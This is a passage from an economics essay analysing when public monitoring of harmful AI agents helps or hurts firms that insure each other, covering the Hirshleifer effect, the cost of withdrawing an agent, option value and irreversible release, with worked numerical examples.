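Suppose that a₂ pays 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, a₄ pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and a₁ and a₃ never pay. With the perfect signal, result 1 means that the state is 1, where neither a₁ nor a₂ pays. Result 2 means that the state is 2, where neither a₃ nor a₄ pays, so the person always gets nothing. With the useless signal, the result is a coin toss unrelated to the state, so whichever action is available pays half the time and the expected payoff is 0.5. The person has an extra action to choose from after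 either result of the perfect signal, but still does worse with it because the action that would pay in the known state is never available.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let Q = PM as before, where M describes the noise. The condition is that

B(P, yₖ) ⊇ B(Q, yⱼ) whenever Mₖⱼ > 0

If noise can turn the precise signal's result yₖ into the noisy signal's result yⱼ, the condition requires every action available after yⱼ to be available after yₖ too. The precise signal is then at least as good as the noisy one for every payoff function and every set of prior beliefs, because a person who has it can still imitate someone with the noisy signal, as in Blackwell's theorem.

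The four-action example fails this test. Turning a perfect signal into a useless one requires enough noise for either result to become the other. The noise can therefore turn result 1 into result 2, which would make a₄ available, but a₄ is not available after result 1 of the perfect signal.

The two firms fail the condition in the same way. Having no monitor is equivalent to having one that names a firm at random, in which case each firm can secure 68 whether or not it is named. The condition requires that a firm can still secure 68 after a perfect monitor names it, but it can then secure only 36. An imperfect monitor with accuracy q above 0.5 also violates the condition, because a named firm can secure at most 100 − 64q, which is less than 68. Improving a monitor from 75 to 90 per cent accuracy violates it too, since the most a named firm can secure falls from 52 to 42.4.

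Failing the condition does not prove that a monitor does harm, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The firm that is not named has better options than before, and in a different example its gain might outweigh the named firm's loss. In this example, our calculation shows that both firms lose ex ante. Blackwell's theorem does not rule out that loss because the condition fails. Sulganik and Zilcha make the connection to Hirshleifer in a footnote, attributing his result to information removing the chance to insure against bad times.

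In an earlier paper, also called *The Value of Information*, Sulganik and Zilcha (1994) studied two kinds of risk-averse people: those who can hedge in a futures market and those who do not know how long they will live. In both models, more information helps when people cannot share the risk, but often hurts when they can use futures or buy life insurance. Insurance still does not leave firms worse off in the two-firm example. Uninsured firms have a certainty equivalent of 64 however accurate the monitor is, and firms that can insure never do worse than that. A more accurate monitor can hurt insured firms only because insurance had already raised their certainty equivalent above 64.

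### What the loss depends on

The loss in the two-firm example depends on five conditions:

- The firms are risk-averse. If they cared only about average wealth, each would value its position at 68 for every q, and the monitor would cost them nothing. If they were more risk-averse, with utility equal to the natural logarithm of wealth, a perfect monitor would lower the certainty equivalent from 68 to 60, which is twice the loss in the table.
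- The risk is individual, so one firm's bad luck is the other's good luck and they have something to exchange.
- The signal is public. If neither the firms nor their insurers see the result, it cannot affect the price of cover. If only one firm sees it, that firm will want to insure only when it expects to lose, which can also ruin a market but for a different reason.
- The result arrives before the firms have signed a contract. If they have already agreed to split the loss, both end up with 68 whichever firm the monitor names.
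- Nobody can use the result to reduce the loss. If the named firm could switch the agent off in time at no cost, both firms would keep their 100.

The last condition is the least realistic. Economists call the gain from making better decisions the Blackwell effect, and Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) built a theory in which the value of information depends on whether this gain is larger than the Hirshleifer effect. We set the Blackwell effect to zero by assuming that the firms can do nothing, so the 4 they lose to a perfect monitor comes entirely from the Hirshleifer effect. *The Two Faces of Information* studies a similar conflict in an economy without formal insurance contracts. There, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to trade the risk with each other. When trade is the better form of protection, the information is socially undesirable even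 if it is precise and free. People also share too little risk when they have no information, because they ignore how their participation benefits others.

The example also assumes that the firms would have insured each other completely with the monitor off. Because the total loss is always 64, Schlee's theorem then applies, and neither firm can gain from the monitor.

When markets are incomplete, the effect of public news is much less clear. Gottardi and Rahi give an example with four equally likely states and only two assets to trade. Two people face two shocks, each of which helps one of them and hurts the other. News about a shock removes the chance to insure against it, but makes it easier to insure against whatever is still uncertain. Whether the two people gain or lose depends on which shock the news is about. In general, if markets are incomplete enough, some changes in information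 make everyone better off and others make everyone worse off. A planner with the same information and the same assets could always have used the change to make everyone better off. The example of the two firms leaves out the gain from easier insurance against the remaining uncertainty, because their contracts already cover everything that can happen. A firm whose policy covers only some of an agent's errors might benefit from a monitor that gave it more information about the rest.

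### When the same failure hits everyone

Now suppose that the agent's error affects either both firms or neither, with equal probability. Each firm still has an even chance of losing 64, so its average wealth is still 68. But the two firms always end up with the same wealth, either 36 or 100, so an agreement to split losses would never require a payment. Without a monitor, each firm has an expected utility of 8 and a certainty equivalent of 64. A monitor of any accuracy leaves these figures unchanged, because the firms could not insure each other even without one.

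Most risks fall between these extremes. If the two firms' errors are independent and each firm has an even chance of losing, then exactly one firm loses half the time, and both or neither lose the other half. By splitting losses, each firm can reach a certainty equivalent of 65.98, so a perfect monitor costs each firm 1.98, about half as much as when exactly one firm must lose. If both or neither lose nine times out of ten, the monitor costs each firm only 0.39. Adding more firms with independent errors raises the cost again, because a large pool brings each firm close to a sure 68, and a perfect monitor then costs each firm nearly 4.

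For AI, common risk is a serious possibility, because many businesses depend on a few models. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, says in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the usual tests of insurability to the failure of a model that many businesses use. Such a failure is easier to insure because it is random and the businesses cannot cause it by being careless. But they would all make claims at the same time, and they would not be willing to pay a premium high enough to cover the largest such loss.

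Losses from AI can be linked without being identical. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three ways they could accumulate: everyone may depend on the same component, an outside event may increase losses in otherwise independent deployments, or different businesses' agents may interact in harmful ways. It also suggests that a failure at one provider might be less widespread than it seems, because providers run several model families that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready.

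Whether a risk is common also depends on who can share it. If a large outside insurer could bear both firms' losses at fair odds, each firm could pay 32 and be sure of 68, even though their losses always coincide. A public monitor that revealed the outcome before the firms bought this cover would again reduce the certainty equivalent to 64. A loss common to every user of an agent can be small compared with the wealth of the world's insurers, so news about it could still destroy insurance. Kalinich argues that a loss to a thousand companies at once may be too large for insurers to bear.

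If two firms use the same model, evidence about the model as a whole mostly concerns a risk they share, so they have little mutual insurance for it to destroy. But if they use models from different providers and only one model has a serious flaw, a public test that reveals which model is flawed has the same effect as identifying the firm that will be harmed.

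## Does the loss remain when developers can change what they deploy?

A perfect monitor hurt the two firms because they could do nothing about the agent's error except insure against it. A real firm that expects an error can stop using the agent, and the developer can withdraw, delay or restrict it. The firms then lose only if the insurance they give up is worth more to them than what the warning saves them.

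Hirshleifer allowed for this in a parenthesis and worked out an example of the gain from redirecting production, but he did not compare that gain with the loss.

### Redirecting an investment

The example uses the corn economy again. Everyone has 100 units now and will later have 200 in state a, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 in state b. This time, each person can give up exactly one unit of current corn to get 2.5 more units later, but must choose in advance whether to get them in state a or state b.

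Without news, everyone chooses state b, even though state a is more likely. Corn will be scarcer in state b, so a claim on corn in that state costs 0.5 units of current corn, compared with 0.3 for a claim on corn in state a. The investment is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units if they choose b and 0.75 if they choose a. Each person has 99 units now and will have 200 later in state a or 82.5 in state b.

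If everyone learns that state a is coming, they switch and have 202.5 units later instead of 200. If they learn that state b is coming, they have already chosen correctly and change nothing. The gain from the news was zero in pure exchange, but here it raises expected utility by 0.6 × ln(202.5 / 200), or about 0.0075. That is equivalent to about 0.4 per cent more corn at both dates and in both states.

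A person who learned the state privately would gain about 0.67, or ninety times as much, without making the useful change. If they learn that state a is coming, they still invest for state b, because they can sell the resulting claims to people who do not know the claims are worthless.

These people are identical, so they have no insurance to lose, but the valley and hill farmers do. If we give them the same investment opportunity, an announcement before trading still lowers the valley farmers' expected utility by 0.098, compared with 0.108 when they could not invest. The hill farmers lose 0.076, compared with 0.090. Investing offsets only a little of the loss because each farmer can redirect just one unit of corn. A firm that withdraws a dangerous agent may save much more.

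### When a firm can stop using its agent

In the two-firm example, each firm has wealth of 100, in thousands of dollars, and exactly one will lose 64. Suppose a firm can avoid the loss by withdrawing its agent before the error happens, at a cost of c. Here c includes the expense of getting the work done another way and any profit the firm gives up.

Without a monitor, the firms can split the loss and each end up with 68, or both withdraw and each end up with 100 − c. Withdrawing is better if c is below 32. Having only one firm withdraw is never the best choice, because half the time it would be the wrong firm.

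With a perfect monitor, the named firm withdraws as long as c is below 64. It ends up with 100 − c and the other firm keeps 100. Before the monitor reports, each firm is equally likely to be named, so its certainty equivalent is

CE = ¼(10 + √(100 − c))²

| Cost of withdrawing (c) | Certainty equivalent, no monitor | Average wealth, perfect monitor | Certainty equivalent, perfect monitor | Gain or loss |
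|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.00 | 90.00 | 89.72 | +9.72 |
| 32 | 68.00 | 84.00 | 83.23 | +15.23 |
| 40 | 68.00 | 80.00 | 78.73 | +10.73 |
| 50 | 68.00 | 75.00 | 72.86 | +4.86 |
| 60 | 68.00 | 70.00 | 66.62 | −1.38 |
| 64 | 68.00 | 68.00 | 64.00 | −4.00 |

The monitor is worth most when c is 32, because without it the firms have no good way to choose between withdrawing and carrying on. When firms lose very little by withdrawing, they would withdraw anyway, and the monitor's only benefit is that one of them doesn't have to.

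When c is 60, the monitor prevents a loss of 64 at a cost of 60, so it raises average wealth by 2. But each firm now risks being the one that has to withdraw, and this risk costs it 3.38. Both firms are therefore worse off ex ante, even though the monitor prevents harm and saves money on average.

The monitor makes no difference at the cost c that sets the certainty equivalent to 68. Then 10 + √(100 − c) = 2√68 = 16.492, so √(100 − c) = 6.492 and c = 57.85. The firms gain from the monitor if c is lower, but would rather not have it if c is higher, because withdrawing then saves less than 6.15 of the loss of 64, or slightly under a tenth.

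This break-even point depends on how much the firms dislike risk. Economists often measure this dislike by relative risk aversion, the number γ in the utility function w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where w is wealth. Square-root utility corresponds to a γ of 0.5, and logarithmic utility to a γ of 1.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Cost of withdrawing above which a perfect monitor does harm | Share of the loss that withdrawal saves at that cost |
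|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.85 | 10% |
| 1 | 53.76 | 16% |
| 2 | 48.48 | 24% |
| 4 | 42.86 | 33% |

Economists commonly assume values of 1 or more, so a tenth is probably too low a threshold. But a perfect monitor cannot hurt the firms if c is below 32, however risk-averse they are. Both would have withdrawn without it, so the named firm still has 100 − c, and the other firm saves c.

The threshold is also somewhat higher when harm is less common. One in ten of the thousand firms will lose $64,000. A public list of the victims does harm if withdrawing costs more than about $54,500, and so saves less than about 15 per cent of the loss. If withdrawing costs $20,000, the list is worth about $4,300 to each firm before anyone knows who is on it, three times the $1,440 it costs each firm when nobody can act on it.

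The reversal still occurs when developers can adjust what they deploy, but only if adjusting saves little. This seems unlikely for invoice errors, because doing without the agent would have to be nearly as bad for the firm as the error itself. That could happen if the firm had reorganised its business around the agent and no longer had staff who could do the work, or if much of the harm could no longer be prevented when the warning came.

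### Monitors too weak to change a decision

With a less accurate monitor, the named firm may not find it worthwhile to withdraw. Suppose again that the monitor names the right firm with probability q, and that an outside insurer then sells cover at fair odds. The firms need an outside insurer because they can no longer cancel out each other's risk if only one of them withdraws. The named firm can buy full cover for 64q or withdraw at a cost of c, so it withdraws only if q is above c / 64.

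| Accuracy of the monitor (q) | Certainty equivalent, c = 20 | Certainty equivalent, c = 40 | Certainty equivalent, c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.00 | 68.00 | 68.00 |
| 60% | 80.00 | 67.85 | 67.85 |
| 70% | 80.40 | 70.01 | 67.39 |
| 75% | 81.99 | 71.50 | 67.05 |
| 90% | 86.67 | 75.87 | 65.50 |
| 100% | 89.72 | 78.73 | 66.62 |

When c is 40, the named firm does not withdraw until accuracy reaches 62.5 per cent. Improving the monitor's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent therefore changes only the price of insurance, and lowers the certainty equivalent from 68 to 67.85. Once the named firm starts to withdraw, the certainty equivalent rises, returning to 68 at 63.3 per cent accuracy. At 70 per cent the firms are clearly better off than at 50 per cent, even though three in ten withdrawals are unnecessary.

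When c is 60, the named firm does not act until accuracy reaches 93.75 per cent, and by then the certainty equivalent has fallen to 64.98. Greater accuracy then raises it, but even a perfect monitor does not bring it back to 68. When c is 20, greater accuracy never does harm, because both firms withdraw if they have no monitor or a poor one, and so have no risk left to insure.

Whether more precision helps can therefore depend on how precise the monitor already is. When c is 40, a 60 per cent monitor slightly raises the cost of risk, but a more precise one would not necessarily raise it further.

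Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved more generally in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain why in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. A person with no information takes the same action whatever the signal shows. A slightly informative signal changes their beliefs, and therefore their best action, only slightly, and a small change to an action that was already nearly right gains very little.

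Suppose a developer can release an agent to any share of its customers. Ideally it would release a safe agent to all of them and a harmful one to none. Its loss is the square of the gap between the share it chooses and the ideal share. If the agent is equally likely to be safe or harmful, a test with accuracy q reduces the expected loss by (q − ½)². A test that is 55 per cent accurate therefore provides only 1 per cent of the reduction that a perfect test would, and one that is 75 per cent accurate provides 25 per cent.

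If the value of information starts out flat, it must later rise at an increasing rate for information to be worth anything. According to Chade and Schlee, this means that people will not buy small quantities of information, their demand for it will jump as its price falls, and they will tend to specialise in producing it.

Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many possible states, finitely many signal results, and informativeness that increases smoothly from zero. They also assumed that the best action does not jump as soon as the person has a little information. The two-firm example shows why this last condition matters. If c is exactly 32, the firms are indifferent between withdrawing and insuring, so even a 51 per cent monitor gives them a reason to choose one over the other, and it raises the certainty equivalent from 68 to 68.32.

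The conclusion can also fail for signals that are rarely informative but conclusive when they are. Suppose c is 40 and a monitor identifies the victim with certainty one time in ten and otherwise gives no result. Firms using it to guess the victim would be right 55 per cent of the time. This monitor raises the certainty equivalent to 69.04, while an ordinary 55 per cent monitor lowers it to 67.96. Adding a random guess whenever the first monitor gives no result would turn it into the second, so the first is more precise in Blackwell's sense. An incident report that catches an agent in the act is more like the first monitor, while a slightly worrying score on a safety test is more like the second.

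Chade and Schlee consider their own conditions for the result restrictive, but think it would be difficult to rule out this pattern in a very general model. The pattern also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the pattern reverses under one natural measure, so that each additional amount of information is worth no more than the one before.

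The result gives no strong reason to fear weak monitors. A little information usually brings little benefit, but it also does little harm to insurance, as the figures for the two firms showed.

### Genetic tests and the cost of prevention

The closest published parallel to the withdrawal example is *Genetic Testing with Primary Prevention and Moral Hazard* (Bardey and De Donder, 2015), which models a free test that tells people whether their risk of developing a disease is high or low. Insurers see the result and charge accordingly, and nobody can buy insurance against a bad result beforehand. Precautions reduce the chance of illness for high-risk people but not for low-risk people.

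Whether the test is worth taking depends on the cost of the precautions:

- If precautions are cheap, people who have not taken the test take them anyway. The advantage of the test is that low-risk people can stop. This is worth more as precautions become more expensive.
- If precautions cost more, only people with a bad result take them. The advantage of the test is that high-risk people protect themselves, which is worth less as precautions become more expensive.
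- If precautions are very expensive, nobody takes them. The test then only replaces an average premium with a gamble between a high premium and a low one, so a risk-averse person should refuse it.

People therefore take the test only if the cost of precautions is neither too high nor too low. In the two-firm example, the monitor helps even when withdrawal is cheap, because withdrawing removes the whole risk. A high-risk person who takes precautions may still be more likely to fall ill than a low-risk person, and pay more for insurance. When Bardey and De Donder assume that precautions are effective enough to remove this gap in risk, the test has a positive value even if precautions are very cheap.

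This matters for AI because developers often restrict an agent rather than withdraw it. A firm that learns its agent is dangerous might require a person to approve every large payment. If the agent could still make errors in small payments, the firm would pay a higher premium than a firm with a safe agent. Without the monitor, both firms might have required approvals and paid the same premium. The monitor would save the safe firm the cost of approvals, but if approvals were cheap, that saving might not make up for the insurance the monitor removed.

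The insurer may also be unable to check whether a firm is taking precautions. Bardey and De Donder assume that insurers respond by offering only partial cover, so that customers have a reason to be careful. This makes the test less valuable if only people with a bad result take precautions, but more valuable if precautions are cheap enough for untested people to take them too. This is because untested people have less reason to be careful than people who know they are at high risk, so insurers must leave more of an untested person's loss uncovered. Peter, Richter and Thistle (2017), in *Endogenous information, adverse selection, and prevention*, also weigh the benefit of changing one's behaviour after a test against the risk of a higher premium.

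### What models with production show

Eckwert and Zilcha have studied the same conflict in whole economies, where producers can respond to news before they know how their investments will turn out. Their 1998 paper, *The Value of Information in Some General Equilibrium Models*, extended Blackwell's theorem to a class of production economies in which people's relative or absolute risk aversion does not vary with wealth. It also showed that adding markets for sharing risk could undo the result.

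*The Value of Information in Production Economies* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2001) reached a similar conclusion for economies where consumers are risk-averse and producers care only about average profits. Blackwell's theorem holds in these economies if there is no market for sharing risk. If there is such a market and consumers have constant relative risk aversion, better information may leave some people worse off and nobody better off.

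The value of information also depends on which risks it is about. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, distinguish risks that people can trade from risks that they cannot. In their model, as Hatchondo describes it, productivity depends on the sum of two random amounts, and people get partial information about one of them before they trade. Information about a risk that nobody can trade always has a positive value, because it improves decisions without destroying any insurance.

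When the agent's error hits either both firms or neither, for example, they cannot insure each other, and their certainty equivalent without a monitor is 64. If withdrawing costs 60, a perfect monitor raises it to 66.62. When exactly one firm was going to suffer the error, the same monitor lowered the certainty equivalent from 68 to 66.62 at the same withdrawal cost. The firms end up in the same position with the monitor in both cases, but without it they are better off when they can insure each other.

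In the 2003 model, information about risks that people can trade may have a negative value if their relative risk aversion is above a critical level, which is less than 0.5. People with square-root utility are above that level, and people with logarithmic utility are well above it. If the two-firm example behaved the same way, the firms would lose from the monitor at every cost of withdrawal, but they lose only when withdrawing costs more than 57.85.

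The two results are consistent because the value of a warning depends on what people can do with it. A firm that withdraws at a cost of 20 avoids a loss of 64, while a producer who adjusts an investment already close to optimal gains much less.

In an earlier working paper with the same title as the 2003 article, Eckwert and Zilcha (1999) concluded that information could have a negative value in a production economy even without insurance markets. They found that, as a rule of thumb, information is worth less when the economy allocates large shared risks more efficiently.

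### Faster progress, worse risk-sharing

In Drees and Eckwert's model, people can respond to news, produce more as a result and still be worse off. After seeing the public signals about project quality, they choose how much effort x to put into research and development. A project of quality A later produces x + A, so a person with a promising project expects to be richer.

Drees and Eckwert compare two extremes. In one, people bear all the risk of their own projects. In the other, an insurer offers to swap a project's uncertain quality for the average quality of projects with the same signal. The swap is fair, so everyone accepts it in full, but it is offered only after the signal arrives, so it doesn't insure them against a bad signal.

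Suppose quality is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, and the cost of effort is ½x². The example is made up, but it satisfies the model's assumptions.

| | Expected utility | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no signal | 0.241 | 0.662 |
| No insurance, perfect signal | 0.255 | 0.640 |
| Full insurance, no signal | 0.290 | 0.618 |
| Full insurance, perfect signal | 0.255 | 0.640 |

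The signal makes people without insurance better off, by the equivalent of about 1.4 per cent of their consumption, because they can work harder when their project is bad and relax when it is good. It makes people with insurance worse off, by the equivalent of about 3.4 per cent, because a perfect signal leaves no risk to insure and they end up in the same position as people without insurance. They still adjust their effort, but this makes up for only part of the difference in project quality. The person with the bad project works more than 50 per cent harder and still consumes only 1.28, compared with 2 for the person with the good one.

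In the insured economy, average effort nevertheless rises by about 3.6 per cent. People respond more strongly to bad news than to good news, so those with bad projects add more effort than those with good ones cut. Drees and Eckwert prove that this happens whenever people can fully share the remaining risk. Without insurance, more precise information speeds up technological progress if people are only slightly risk-averse, but may slow it down if they are very risk-averse.

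Higher output also makes research cheaper for the next generation. The first generation loses from better information in the insured economy because it bears more risk and comes too early to benefit from faster progress. Later generations also bear more risk, but they start from better technology, and the model does not determine in general which effect is larger. Schlee's result that better information makes everyone worse off therefore does not carry over to this economy.

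The benefit to later generations does not come from insured people making better decisions for themselves. Eckwert and Zilcha's *Economic implications of better information in a dynamic framework* finds something similar for education. Young people use a public signal about their abilities to decide how much to invest in their education, yet when they can share risk, better information may harm everyone.

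### How far this applies to AI

In Drees and Eckwert's model, a unit of effort adds one unit of output whether the project is good or bad. The signal therefore cannot help direct effort to where it is most productive, and people with bad projects respond by putting in more effort. A firm that learns its agent is dangerous would usually use it less. The withdrawal example is closer to this behaviour. It is also more favourable to monitoring, because a firm that withdraws its agent can avoid most of its loss.

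On the other hand, the effect on later generations has a plausible counterpart in AI. If a monitor shows why an agent fails, the developer may be able to build a safer successor, whose users would benefit even if the monitor had made it harder for the first users to insure. A calculation that covered only the first users, as in the two-firm example, would then understate the monitor's value.

Developers also need to be able to act on the particular kind of information they receive. In the withdrawal example, the named firm can stop using its agent while the other firm carries on. Suppose instead that only the developer can withdraw the agent, and only for both firms at once, at a cost of 40 to each. Knowing which firm will lose 64 does not help the developer decide, because it already knew that one of them would. It would leave the agent running, and a perfect public monitor would lower the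 firms' certainty equivalent from 68 to 64. If each firm could withdraw separately at the same cost, the monitor would instead raise the certainty equivalent to 78.73.

Classifiers that block individual requests can respond to very specific information, often at little cost. Withdrawing a model from all its users is much cruder and more expensive, but it suits evidence that the whole model is dangerous. If the users cannot pass this shared risk to anyone else, Eckwert and Zilcha's result about untradable risks suggests that the information is beneficial. The Hirshleifer effect is most likely to remain in cases like the last example, where the information is about individual firms but the response affects everyone.

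In practice, it may be difficult to tell how much a response will save. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about using AI to prevent damage to buildings. The value of a warning about a leaking pipe depends on whether the owner acts, how much damage this avoids, and the cost of the work and of false alarms. An insurer therefore needs evidence that closing the valve or repairing the roof reduces damage, which a model's skill at spotting damage does not provide.

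The same is true of a monitor that is good at identifying dangerous agents. A developer would also need to know what its customers would use instead, since they might pay to switch to another agent with the same fault without avoiding the loss. The withdrawal example rules this out by assuming that a firm that stops using its agent is completely safe. It also assumes that whoever decides whether to withdraw bears the full cost of the error, but developers often don't.

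## What difference does it make that some harms cannot be undone?

A warning is useful only if it comes while there is still harm to prevent. Some harm is irreversible, meaning that no later action can undo even part of it, so it matters when a monitor reports. Irreversibility makes an accurate monitor more valuable before deployment. Once the harm can no longer be prevented, a report may mainly reveal who has lost.

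### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer could run an agent for two years. A safe agent earns $10 million and a harmful one costs $30 million, as in the earlier release example, but these amounts now apply to each year. The chance that the agent is harmful is 20 per cent. At the end of the first year, laboratory research will show whether the agent is harmful, whether or not the developer has released it. Once the agent is released, nobody can recall it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and other people copy them.

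Releasing the agent immediately earns an average of $2 million a year, or $4 million in total. Without the research, waiting would only give up a year's profit. With the research, a developer that waits will release the agent only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 million on average. The developer should therefore wait, even though immediate release is profitable on average and the developer does not mind risk.

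Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar one in the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simpler version. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now, later or never, but cannot restore it. Let B₀ and B₁ be the later benefits of wild and developed land, and let θ be whatever the planner does not yet know about them. The option value of leaving the land wild at first is

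OV = E[max(B₀(θ), B₁(θ))] − max(E[B₀(θ)], E[B₁(θ)])

The first term is the planner's expected payoff from choosing after learning θ, and the second is the expected payoff from choosing without knowing θ. Option value is never negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it. For the AI developer, option value is $8 million − $2 million = $6 million.

The research itself is worth less than the option value. Without any research to wait for, a developer would have released the agent at once and made $4 million on average, so the research adds only $4 million. Fisher and Hanemann show that option value is always at least as large as the value of the information. The OECD calls option value in this sense quasi-option value.

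Fisher and Hanemann also calculate an option value for land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to produce corn that regrows every year. In this partly hypothetical case, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate gain is larger than that. A planner who overlooked the chance to learn would develop it for any immediate gain.

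Suppose the AI developer has a test that gives its result before the first year begins. Without the test, a developer that can withdraw the agent after a year does best to release it at once and withdraw it if the research shows harm. This plan is worth $2 million + $8 million = $10 million. A developer that cannot withdraw the agent does best to wait, which is worth $8 million. A perfect test raises both values to $16 million.

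| Accuracy of the pre-release test | Value if the developer can withdraw the agent ($m) | Value if it cannot ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Once the test is good enough to affect the decision, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $140,000 if the developer can withdraw the agent and $200,000 if it cannot, because a harmful agent that is wrongly cleared does two years of harm instead of one when it cannot be withdrawn. A weak test is worth less in the irreversible case, because the developer would wait for the research whatever the result.

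### Does a better monitor next year call for more caution this year?

If the choice is all or nothing and irreversible, the prospect of better information can only favour waiting. Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* and then considers the case where people can choose how much to commit.

Let x be the amount a developer deploys this year, and ξ the probabilities it will assign to the possible states of the world after next year's signal. Let J(x, ξ) be the best expected payoff it can then achieve. Epstein's theorem concerns ∂J/∂x, the effect of deploying a little more now on that later payoff:

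- If ∂J/∂x is concave in ξ, a more precise future signal never increases the best x.
- If ∂J/∂x is convex in ξ, a more precise future signal never reduces it.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signals and the probabilities.

A more precise signal will move the developer's beliefs further from where they are today, although on average they will stay the same. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average value, so in the first case the developer expects this year's deployment to be worth less next year, and deploys less.

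One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Let x be the amount of farmland left unpaved. Leaving another acre has no later value if the planner will want to pave it anyway, and has positive value if the planner will wish there were more farmland. This later value is the larger of zero and a quantity that is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex in the probabilities, and better future information leads the planner to keep more farmland.

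The answer is less clear for saving, although spending is also irreversible. Suppose someone will learn more next year about the return on their savings. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the person saves more now if they are willing to move consumption between years, so that they can take advantage of a high return. If they strongly prefer steady consumption, they save less, because they expect to be better off later when they can divide their money better.

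Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a case closer to AI deployment. People choose how much to consume now, and again later, of a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the eventual damage depends on the total. Scientists will learn more about the damage before the later choice. Should people consume less now because of this?

With better information, people will choose more wisely later and can expect to be better off, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future consumption more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now. Which effect is stronger depends on two properties of the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much extra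 they save when the future becomes riskier.

Gollier and colleagues prove that when the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, better information reduces consumption now if and only if P > 2A. With constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition becomes γ < 1. For this kind of utility function, the rule holds for any risk. For any function outside the family this kind belongs to, better information increases caution for some risks and reduces it for others.

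Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. If P is at least 2A, this constraint strengthens the case for caution. Otherwise, its effect conflicts with the effect of better information.

In their simulations, each unit consumed does damage worth either 0.8 or 1.15 units, with equal probability, and the best signal moves these odds to 70:30. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of that signal reduces current consumption from 10 to 4 if the stock is reversible and to less than 2 if it is not. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the signal affects consumption only if the stock is irreversible and the signal is informative enough. When γ is 2, better information raises consumption in the reversible case and can raise or lower it in the irreversible case. Economists usually assume a γ of 1 or more, so this theory does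 not generally support the view that people should be more careful now because they will know more later.

Narain and colleagues argue that the case for caution is broader than this suggests. The irreversibility effect may exist even when Gollier's conditions fail, they say, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also trace the savings exception to people's unwillingness to move consumption between years. In simulations that separate this unwillingness from risk aversion, better information reduced savings only when people were unwilling to move consumption, never because of risk aversion alone. The irreversibility effect still holds if benefits simply add up over time, as they usually do in assessments of investments.

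Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that a society cannot quickly recover what it spent on pollution control if the damage turns out to be small. Similarly, a company that dismantles a useful AI service and loses the staff who ran it might be unable to restore the service quickly. In such cases, the prospect of better information is also a reason to delay the precaution.

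These changes in behavior do not determine whether the information is good for people. Epstein notes that earlier information always raises a risk-averse person's expected utility, even when its effect on what they do first is ambiguous. A developer may deploy more this year because it expects a better monitor next year, and still be better off with that monitor. More caution is not evidence of a benefit either. In the insured economy that Drees and Eckwert studied, more precise news made people work harder on average, and the first generation was worse off.

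### When the report comes too late

Suppose the two firms each have wealth of 100, in thousands of dollars, and the agent has already made the error that will cost one of them 64. Neither firm knows which, and they have not yet insured each other. If nothing reveals the victim, they can still agree to split the loss, so each is sure to have 68.

A public report that names the victim makes this agreement impossible, but may allow the victim to undo a share r of the loss. The victim then ends up with 36 + 64r and the other firm with 100. We assume that without the report, the victim would discover the error too late to undo any of the loss.

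If r is zero, the news only reveals who loses, and more precise monitoring reduces welfare, just as it did when the firms could not respond at all.

If r is above zero, the firms are in the same position as when the named firm could withdraw its agent, here at a cost of 64(1 − r). With square-root utility, the report therefore helps only if the victim can recover more than 6.15 of the 64 (about 10 per cent), which would leave it with more than 42.15.

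For any constant relative risk aversion γ other than 1, the victim's break-even wealth is the amount that makes expected utility with the report equal to the utility of a sure 68:

36 + 64r = [2 × 68^(1 − γ) − 100^(1 − γ)]^(1/(1 − γ))

With logarithmic utility, the corresponding condition is that 100 × (36 + 64r) = 68², which gives an r of exactly 0.16.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Wealth the victim needs | Share of the loss the report must allow it to undo |
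|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.15 | 10% |
| 1 | 46.24 | 16% |
| 3 | 54.84 | 29% |
| 10 | 63.07 | 42% |
| No upper limit | 68 | 50% |

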